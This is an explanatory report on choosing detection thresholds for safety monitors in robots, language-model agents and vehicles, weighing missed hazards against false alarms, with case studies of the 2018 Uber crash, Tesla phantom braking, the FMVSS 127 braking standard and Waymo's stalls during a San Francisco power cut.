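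A false alarm harms these agents more than the robots in *RESCUE*. The robot loses time but always gets another attempt, while the language-model agent is limited to 15 actions and can fail the task.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, explain why a more accurate estimate of failure risk may not help. Two situations can have the same high risk even though a stronger model could still rescue one and nobody could rescue the other. In their ALFWorld tests, among situations with a failure score above 0.7, the best choice was to call for help in 46% and to give up in 48%. Adjusting the scores to match observed failure rates doesn't separate these cases. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a controller on the results of intervening. On 300 new tasks, it called for help less often than a controller based on failure risk (35% of tasks against 48%), and the agent succeeded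 more often (45% against 37%).

Restarting has a similar limitation. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that a second attempt helps only if the first went wrong by chance. In repeated runs of two coding agents, task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes and chance for 42%. The alarms they tested mostly identified difficult tasks, on which a retry is likely to fail again.

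The value of acting on an alarm also depends on whether the restarted run can use the earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail, using a threshold that allowed false alarms on 25% of successful runs. Restarting one agent from scratch raised its success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the old run's edits, the rate reached 71.8%, but this took 44% more computation than running the agent once without a monitor. Of the runs that the monitor had stopped needlessly, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the edits remained available.

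### When a miss injures someone

*RESCUE* does not account for damage or injury from missed failures, which matter most for a shield. All its experiments were run in simulation, and every failure was a timeout. The researchers chose the values assigned to time and resets instead of measuring them in a workplace. They also assumed that a new attempt is as likely to fail as any other, which Shi and Assunção's results make doubtful. For false alarms, that assumption makes little difference. Even if every needlessly stopped attempt succeeded on the next try, the break-even rate in the worked example would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

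Adding an injury changes the result far more. Suppose each failure that runs its course does harm worth M resets, and an alarm prevents that harm. A correct alarm now saves M as well as the wasted time. A false alarm also becomes somewhat more expensive, because the new attempt brings a new risk of injury. The break-even rate becomes

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × [c(T_f − t_d) + M] / [K + M × p/(1 − p)]

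With the other figures for OpenVLA-OFT unchanged, this gives:

| Harm from an uncaught failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% |
| 10 resets | 50% |
| 100 resets | 82% |

The monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, which did more harm than good when failures only wasted time, becomes worth using once an uncaught failure does harm equivalent to about 0.6 resets. As M grows, the break-even false-alarm rate approaches 87.9%, the share of failures that the monitor catches. It can go no higher because a monitor that stops successes as often as failures is stopping attempts at random, which does not reduce the number of injuries per completed task.

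The calculation assumes that every correct alarm comes before the injury. The monitor's average alarm came at step 133, and by then an arm could already have hit someone. If only half of the correct alarms came in time, the injury would have to be about 1.3 times as bad as a reset before using the monitor did more good than harm. The calculation also assumes that stopping does no harm of its own.

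The risk of severe harm can therefore justify an alarm rule that would otherwise be wasteful. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) treats unfamiliar camera images and erratic planned actions as warning signs. Its standard rule raises an alarm only when both appear, which avoids many false alarms and still predicts 91% of failures. For robots that could endanger people or damage expensive objects, the paper suggests that an alarm on either sign may be preferable, since it catches more failures, and sooner. The number of extra false alarms worth accepting depends on M, the same kind of cost ratio used to set a detection threshold.

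## How is a detection threshold chosen, and what does the choice say about safety and progress?

If a designer can quantify how bad each kind of error is, a short calculation gives the best threshold. If not, the designer usually caps the rate of one error and accepts the resulting rate of the other.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, given what the detector has observed. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Permitting the action has an expected cost of p × C_M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

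p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Suppose carrying dirt into the clean room is as bad as 19 needless trips to the washing bay. The shield should then treat the floor as wet whenever the probability of a spill exceeds 1/20, or 5%. For the permission proposition "washed", the hazard is that the wheels are still dirty, so with the same 19-to-1 weighting the shield should treat the wheels as washed only if the probability that they are clean is at least 95%.

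C_M is usually smaller than the harm of a violation, because many misses never lead to one. If half of missed spills end with a contaminated robot in the clean room, C_M is half the harm. C_FA varies too, since a false alarm is harmless on a trip back to the depot. A fixed threshold relies on the average of each.

Bayes' rule turns the same condition into one about the detector's score:

P(score | spill) / P(score | no spill) > (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

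The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the score is over a spill than over dry floor. On the right, π is the base rate, the share of patches that have spills. If 2% of patches have spills and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio must exceed 49/19, or about 2.6. In a drier building, where each error is as harmful as before but only 0.2% of patches have spills, the ratio must exceed 499/19, or about 26, so the robot needs evidence about ten times as strong.

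Designers who have only test counts can compare thresholds directly. In the invented example of 1,000 patches with 20 spills, each policy is the cheapest for some range of costs:

| Policy | Spills missed | False alarms | Cheapest if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| never report a spill | 20 | 0 | fewer than 0.7 false alarms |
| threshold 0.8 | 6 | 10 | 0.7 to 9.8 false alarms |
| threshold 0.5 | 2 | 49 | 9.8 to 98 false alarms |
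| threshold 0.3 | 1 | 147 | 98 to 833 false alarms |
| always report a spill | 0 | 980 | more than 833 false alarms |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, prevents one miss and adds 98 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than 98 false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the break-even rate from the same kind of comparison, between using a monitor and using none.

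### Reading a threshold backwards

The cost rule also works in reverse. If a shield blocks at probability t, and its designer chose t to minimise expected cost, then

C_M / C_FA = (1 − t) / t

Medical researchers use this relation in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a test is worth acting on. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That threshold means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* equates a threshold of 5% with a ratio of about 19, and one of 30% with a ratio of about 2.33.

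The method then scores a test by its net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and the last factor converts false alarms into the same units as hits. A useful test must have a higher net benefit than both acting on every case and acting on none. With t = 5%, the robot's network at a score threshold of 0.5 has a net benefit of 18/1,000 − 49/1,000 × 1/19, or about 0.015, compared with −0.032 for blocking everywhere and 0 for blocking nowhere.

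The backward reading requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 5% of the patches to which the detector assigns a 5% probability have a spill. If 20% of them do, a shield that blocks at a stated 5% is actually blocking at 20%, and the implied ratio is 4 instead of 19. If only 1% of them do, the ratio is 99. Moving a detector to new surroundings can also make its probabilities wrong. If a detector is calibrated for the building with 2% spills and the operator moves it to the one with 0.2%, a stated 5% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.5%. The shield then behaves as if a miss were about 193 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

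A miscalibrated model can be worse than no model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a prostate biopsy model that underestimated the risk of cancer and so had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

Raw network scores are often not probabilities. In the robot's example, only 27% of the patches that scored above 0.5 were wet, whereas with calibrated scores more than half would have been. As the table shows, a threshold of 0.5 is suitable here when a miss is 10 to 98 times as bad as a false alarm, not when the two errors are equally bad.

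A threshold may also reflect no preference between missed detections and false alarms. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of antibiotic-resistant bacteria in wounds, uses 50% as a neutral reference point for reporting results and warns that it is not an optimised clinical boundary. Many detectors probably run at 0.5 only because it is a neutral default.

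### Capping one error

Designers often can't agree on a number for how bad a violation is, or refuse to give one. They can instead set a maximum miss rate and look for the detector rule with the fewest false alarms within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a constant, but the designer now picks the constant that makes the miss rate equal to the limit. For the robot, a limit of 5% leads to the score threshold of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

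This method doesn't require the designer to know the base rate or state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but any cap on the miss rate still implies a tradeoff between the two. In the building with 2% spills, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% makes sense only if a miss is worse than 98 false alarms. In the building with 0.2% spills, the same change prevents a tenth as many misses and adds slightly more false alarms, so a miss would have to be worse than 998 false alarms. A designer who imposes the same cap on both buildings therefore accepts about ten times as many extra false alarms for each miss prevented in the second.

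Neyman and Pearson's result also assumes that the designer knows how scores are distributed over spills and dry floor. In practice, there is only a sample. Conformal calibration turns a sample into a guarantee as follows:

1. Collect n pictures of real spills that the network never saw in training.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a maximum miss rate α, let k be α(n + 1), rounded down.
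4. Report "spill" for every score at or above the k-th lowest.

If the next spill resembles the collected ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls below the k-th lowest score is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 99 spills and a cap of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A cap of 1% needs at least 99 spills and a cap of 0.1% at least 999, which may take years to collect if spills are rare. (The same technique can produce a prediction set, a list of all the labels that remain plausible, instead of a single label.)

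The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and an unlucky set of 99 spills can easily produce a threshold whose real miss rate is 7%. It is also an average over conditions, so the detector could miss 1% of spills by day and 20% at night. Finally, it applies to a single look, whereas a violation depends on a series of looks.

### Requiring several alarms

When the robot gets several looks at the same patch, the shield can require k alarms in n looks. Suppose one look has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With three looks, the rates for the final decision are:

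| Alarms required | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, some shared causes | False alarms, some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.01% | 25.6% | 1.0% |

The last two columns assume that 1% of spills are invisible on every look and 1% of dry patches trigger an alarm on every look, while the error rates of a single look stay the same. Requiring two alarms in three looks lowers both error rates compared with one look, because the extra looks supply new evidence. Moving the threshold could not lower both. Shared causes limit the gain, since the dry patches that always look wet leave a false-alarm rate of 1% even when all three alarms are required.

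Voting also takes time. At 30 metres a second, the car in the earlier braking example had only three looks, so a rule that needed two alarms could use up most of its margin. Voting also treats a score just above the threshold the same as a very high one.

### Capping false alarms over a whole run

Multiplying likelihood ratios keeps the strength of each piece of evidence. The same detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, so the shield starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 0.90/0.05 = 18 after each alarm and by 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105 after each look without one. On dry floor, these factors average exactly 1, because 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 = 1. The expected evidence value after the next look therefore equals the current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

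A gambler who starts with 1 euro in a fair game, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. More generally, by Ville's inequality, if the evidence starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average when nothing is wrong, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A shield that reacts only when the evidence reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however many times it looks. A detector that reacts to every alarm has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 looks, even at a false-alarm rate of 1% per look.

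Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use this idea to check a safety proof while a machine is running. Their barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that is at least 1 outside the safe region and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B starts at 0.1 and really has these properties, the machine stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. But a B learned from data may fail once conditions change. At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

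1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is a bet that depends only on earlier steps. The bet grows when B has recently been rising and drops to zero when B has been falling. This prevents a problem with the simple product above, in which ten looks without an alarm would reduce the evidence so much that a new spill would need nine alarms in a row.

The alarm threshold can also vary during the run. For a run of at most K steps, the monitor raises an alarm at step t if the evidence reaches

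a^(K − t) / α

With a = 1, the threshold is the constant 1/α. With a above 1, the threshold starts higher and falls, so early alarms need stronger evidence. In one such setting, with α = 5% and 400 steps, it falls from about 1,090 to 20. With a below 1, the threshold starts lower and rises, which makes early alarms easier to trigger but weakens the guarantee. In a setting that starts at about 7.4, the bound on false alarms is 13.6% instead of 5%. In simulations with a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rates from any starting point were 0.1% for the setting with a above 1, 0.9% for the constant threshold and 3.5% for the setting with a below 1.

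Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, with faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force. An alarm locked the arm's joints. Because leaving the workspace is costly, they chose the impatient setting. In 180 faulty runs, the share that left the workspace fell from 46.1% to 10.6%, and the share that completed the task fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. With the constant threshold, 22.2% left the workspace and just as many runs completed the task, so here the patience of the standard setting gained nothing. The small loss of progress is weak evidence about healthy robots, though, since the faulty ones hardly ever finished anyway. (No fault-free run raised an alarm.)

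The method does not limit missed detections. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm. The cap on false alarms covers only those raised while the certificate is valid. In another simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs although none of them became unsafe. These alarms were statistically correct, but an operator would have counted every one as a needless stop.

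The cap also applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 runs below 5%, an operator could set α to 0.05% per run, which raises the constant threshold from 20 to 2,000 and delays every alarm.

### Two studies of operating points

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata from the recorded steps of software agents and used them to predict failure. One test involved SWE-agent, a system in which a language model repairs faults in computer programs. The monitor raised an alarm when the agent's cycle rate, a measure of how much it repeats earlier kinds of steps, exceeded a threshold. Converting the published percentages into counts for the 400 test runs, of which 337 failed, gives:

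| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged (of 63) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 38 (11.3%) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.917 | 131 (38.9%) | 6 | 95.6% |
| 0.842 | 220 (65.3%) | 23 | 90.5% |
| 0.750 | 287 (85.2%) | 45 | 86.4% |
| flag every run | 337 (100%) | 63 | 84.3% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the highest threshold for automatic resets, where false alarms are disruptive, and the lowest for alerting a human operator. Precision was perfect at the highest threshold, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. Alarms at that threshold also came late, after 59% of the run on average, compared with 39% at the lowest.

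The lowest threshold, 0.750, is harder to justify. Its precision is 86.4%, but flagging every run would be nearly as precise because 84.3% of all runs fail. It also flags 45 of the 63 successes, a false-alarm rate of about 71%. Flagging every run would catch 50 more failures and raise 18 more false alarms, while the next higher threshold avoids 22 false alarms but misses 67 more failures. The 0.750 threshold is therefore the best choice only if a false alarm is between about 2.8 and 3.0 times as bad as a missed failure, and anyone's priorities are unlikely to fall in so narrow a range.

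Precision and recall leave out what each error does to the machine. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score safety and progress separately. They use one reward for staying safe and another for carrying out the mission, and compare the system with and without its monitor:

- Safety gain is the increase in the safety reward due to the monitor.
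- Residual hazard is the safety reward still missing compared with perfect perception.
- Availability cost is the mission reward lost because of the monitor.

The simplest version counts every error equally. Safety gain is then the share of all images in which the monitor catches a detector error, residual hazard is the share in which it misses one, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct output. Guerin and colleagues point out that such choices reflect assumptions about safety that researchers rarely state.

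The driving study *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* used these scores to compare monitors that predict from conditions such as weather, time of day and brightness whether an object detector will miss something. When only misses of a stopped car ahead counted as errors, the results were:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
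| naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The paper favours its own fuzzy-rule monitor, which sorts conditions into overlapping groups that people can inspect, because it rarely interferes. But it caught none of these hazards, so it slightly reduced availability without improving safety. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses while rejecting about 77% of the images without one. A monitor that rejected 77% of images at random would catch about 77% of the hazards. With only about a dozen hazardous images in the test, the difference is roughly one image. The first two columns should also add up to the same total for every monitor, since they all use the same object detector, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. Small differences between the monitors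 therefore mean little.

### Why a safety score is not enough

If standing still is safe, a score that counts only violations gives top marks to a shield that blocks everything else.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation or other basic properties are unusual. In five of 15 tests with artificially degraded images, it left no residual hazard because it rejected every image. With medium blur, the network was wrong on 42.1% of the images and right on 57.9%, and the monitor rejected them all. Only the availability cost reflects the rejection of images the network got right. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for degraded images because such images are rare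 in practice.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Three monitors together caught about half of these errors but also rejected 3.2 good images for every error caught, an availability cost of 31.1%. The image-property monitor was the least efficient addition, since adding it to the other two rejected 4.7 more good images for every additional error caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

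Progress is harder to score than safety, because no finite test can show that a shield violates a liveness property. Designers therefore measure progress within a deadline, for example as the share of parcels delivered in 15 minutes, so a shield that blocks every action scores zero.

Choosing the deadline is a value judgement, because it determines whether a detour after a false alarm has no effect on the success rate or makes the delivery count as a failure. Reporting the average delay as well as the success rate would show the effect of false alarms that delay a delivery but still let it meet a generous deadline.

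### Safety first, or an exchange rate?

Designers can combine the safety and progress scores by putting safety strictly first and comparing progress only among equally safe options. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work beside people, follows this order. A machine-checked proof shows that it always picks the least restrictive action that its safety policy permits, so it never sacrifices any of the policy's safety for progress. Designers can instead weigh the two scores against each other, for example by counting one contaminated clean room as equal to 19 needless washes.

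There are good reasons to rank safety strictly above progress. Under any finite exchange rate between the two, enough small delays outweigh an injury, and many people reject that trade however many delays there are. The company that gains from faster deliveries may not bear the risk, which would give it a motive to set C_M too low. A strict rule is also easier to audit, because an inspector can check whether the robot broke it without first agreeing on how bad a violation is.

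A detector hardly ever reduces the probability of a hazard to zero. If no amount of progress can justify any additional risk, the shield has to block whenever p is above zero, which in practice means always. In the robot example, only a policy of always reporting a spill avoids every miss. One can defend the strict order by applying it only after the detector has supplied its labels, as *LeanSafeHRC*'s proof does by taking the robot's current state as given. The detection threshold then determines how many spills are missing from the shield's input, so whoever chose it has already traded safety for progress.

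Another reply is to tolerate a fixed miss rate, say 5%, and put safety first only above that level. This is workable and is probably what most engineers do. But it implies accepting any number of false alarms to reduce the miss rate from 5.1% to 5%, and none to reduce it further to 4.9%. It also leads to the tenfold difference between the two buildings in how many false alarms are accepted to avoid one miss.

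A finite exchange rate avoids these jumps. Every threshold short of blocking everything accepts some misses, and stating the rate openly lets other people criticise it. It also helps direct effort to where it prevents the most harm. If one building accepts 98 false alarms to prevent a miss and another accepts 998, relaxing the second threshold and tightening the first could prevent more contamination with the same number of needless washes.

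For severe harms, the exchange rate between misses and false alarms may be little more than a guess. Extreme rates also require more precision than detectors have. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the shield should block when the probability of a hazard is about one in a million. To confirm with 95% confidence that hazards appear in fewer than one in a million of the pictures the shield treats as safe, engineers would need to check about three million such pictures and find no hazards. Few robot operators could collect that many, so few could check a threshold set this way for catastrophic harms. An exchange rate is more useful for harms like a dirty floor, where the ratio is modest and the operator can measure the harm from both kinds of error.

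## What have road vehicles shown about the two errors?

Automatic emergency braking is a shield already in many cars. It stops or slows the car when its detector reports an imminent collision, even if the driver doesn't brake. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Self-driving cars rely on detectors for every decision, including when to stop. Both kinds of vehicle have had missed detections and false alarms on public roads, although accident reports and complaints rarely show how often the same detectors were right.

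### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres a second) with an operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the independent National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software did.

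The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the end. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its classification kept changing instead:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
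| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

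Uber's software therefore detected the object but missed the hazard. The proposition that mattered for braking was "something is about to enter the car's path", and the software treated it as false for more than four seconds. The automaton in the delivery robot's shield can keep one wrong label for a whole trip. Uber's software had the opposite weakness, because it discarded correct information each time it assigned a new label.

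When the software did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The operator could take over during the one-second delay, but she received no alert. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

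After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The delay probably made less difference than the limits did. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 40 metres to stop within both limits, so it had to start braking about two seconds before the impact at the latest. When the suppression began, it was only about 22 metres away. Without the delay, the software would have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had reached full force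 at once, but only to about 35 mph if the force had built up at the permitted rate.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for the braking it had given up. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

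Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows the value of braking 1.4 seconds before impact but not how often Volvo's detector would have missed her.

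Uber had a plausible reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though that count does not show how many of the test cars had braked needlessly. A single death is also not enough to work out whether the delay did more harm than good on average, which would require the detector's miss rate and the number of dangerous false stops that the delay prevented. The crash does show that the backup for a suppressed alarm was missing about a third of the time.

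### Phantom braking

A car that slows sharply for no visible reason makes the opposite error, which drivers call "phantom braking". The US regulator, NHTSA, began an inquiry into it on 16 February 2022, after complaints about Tesla cars rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. The inquiry covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, these amount to 25,900 incidents, none of which involved a crash or an injury.

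The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, not automatic emergency braking, which the agency treats as separate. A car on a fast road typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

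Some of the data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. Losing a sensor can make a detector worse at every threshold, so the false alarms don't necessarily mean that Tesla chose a more cautious threshold. The closing document gives no threshold and no count of missed hazards, so it cannot show how much protection, if any, came with the needless braking.

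The same gap makes the later fall in reported incidents hard to interpret. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better perception could explain the fall, but so could a higher threshold that also misses more real hazards. Reporting habits may also have contributed, since NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the inquiry.

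The agency closed the case because the hazard to drivers appeared low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. With no crashes in 25,900 incidents, the crash risk per incident is probably below about 1 in 8,600, if the reported incidents are typical. This is reassuring about brief slowdowns that an attentive driver can override, but it is much weaker evidence about full emergency braking or cars with nobody at the wheel.

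### A standard that limits both errors

The phantom-braking inquiry dealt with false alarms after drivers had complained about them. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets limits on both false alarms and missed detections that a car must meet before it goes on sale. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year.

For missed detections, the standard requires the car to stop or slow in track tests without touching a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in darkness, when 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur. Cars must avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The brakes must also respond to an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.

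Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks, which is known to be difficult for some sensors. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles that are 4.5 metres apart in the neighbouring lanes. In both tests, the system may add at most 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 5.5 mph per second, to any braking by the driver. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, but the agency replied that such small decelerations are hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

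A manufacturer therefore cannot pass the tests by making the brakes respond to everything or to nothing. If no threshold passes all the tests, the manufacturer needs a better detector. The regulator also does not have to say how many needless stops are as bad as one collision, a ratio that would otherwise set the threshold.

However, the limit on false alarms covers far fewer situations than the one on misses. Carmakers and suppliers objected that two scenarios are a poor guide to false braking on real roads, and one industry group pointed out that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA agreed that the tests are not comprehensive but kept them as a minimum, adding that excessive false braking could still count as a safety defect. The Tesla complaints show the kind of braking the tests can miss. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds averages 0.34 g, which would exceed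 the limit if emergency braking caused it during a test, but neither test involves shadows on a sunny road.

The limit on misses also depends on how often the agency repeats a test. Many companies wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, say, five of seven runs. The agency refused to allow any failures under ideal conditions. It requires a single successful run, and expects a car to succeed every time if it chooses to repeat the test. Assuming independent runs, the chances of passing are:

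| Car's true chance of avoiding contact | Passes one run | Passes at least 5 of 7 | Passes all 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 48% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 93% |

A car that succeeds 90% of the time is less likely to pass a single run than to pass the five-of-seven rule, while a car that succeeds 70% of the time is slightly more likely to. Only a test that requires repeated runs without a failure would reliably reject both cars. The agency would need 59 successful runs in a row to establish with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 5% of the time.

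The standard does not yet bind manufacturers, most of which have until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA, the regulator, proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. It is still inviting comments, so the 2029 date stands for now, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

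In 2024, the agency argued that the pedestrian requirements were practicable because at least one of six cars it tested met them all. It now says the technology has progressed less than expected, and that 2025 models have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers, which may change how the standard treats the two errors. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

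### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage caused a surge in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

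The cars may well have recognised the dark traffic lights correctly. They stopped because they were unsure whether it was safe to go, and a rule made them wait for an answer to a confirmation request. If the way was clear, they waited unnecessarily, as they would have after a false alarm. Waymo had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and had found them effective in smaller power cuts. When a car was unsure at a junction, a request delayed it slightly but provided a check on its decision.

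That exchange assumes that few cars need help at once. As an invented example, suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait five minutes for an answer. The team falls behind even with four times the capacity it normally needs, because the power cut affects all the cars at once.

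Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately. Stopping was not necessarily safe for the city either, since Waymo gave the risk of obstructing emergency vehicles as one reason for taking its cars off the road.

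Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This probably works like a change in the base rate, since a car that sees a dark signal is less likely to have misread it when the district has no power. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

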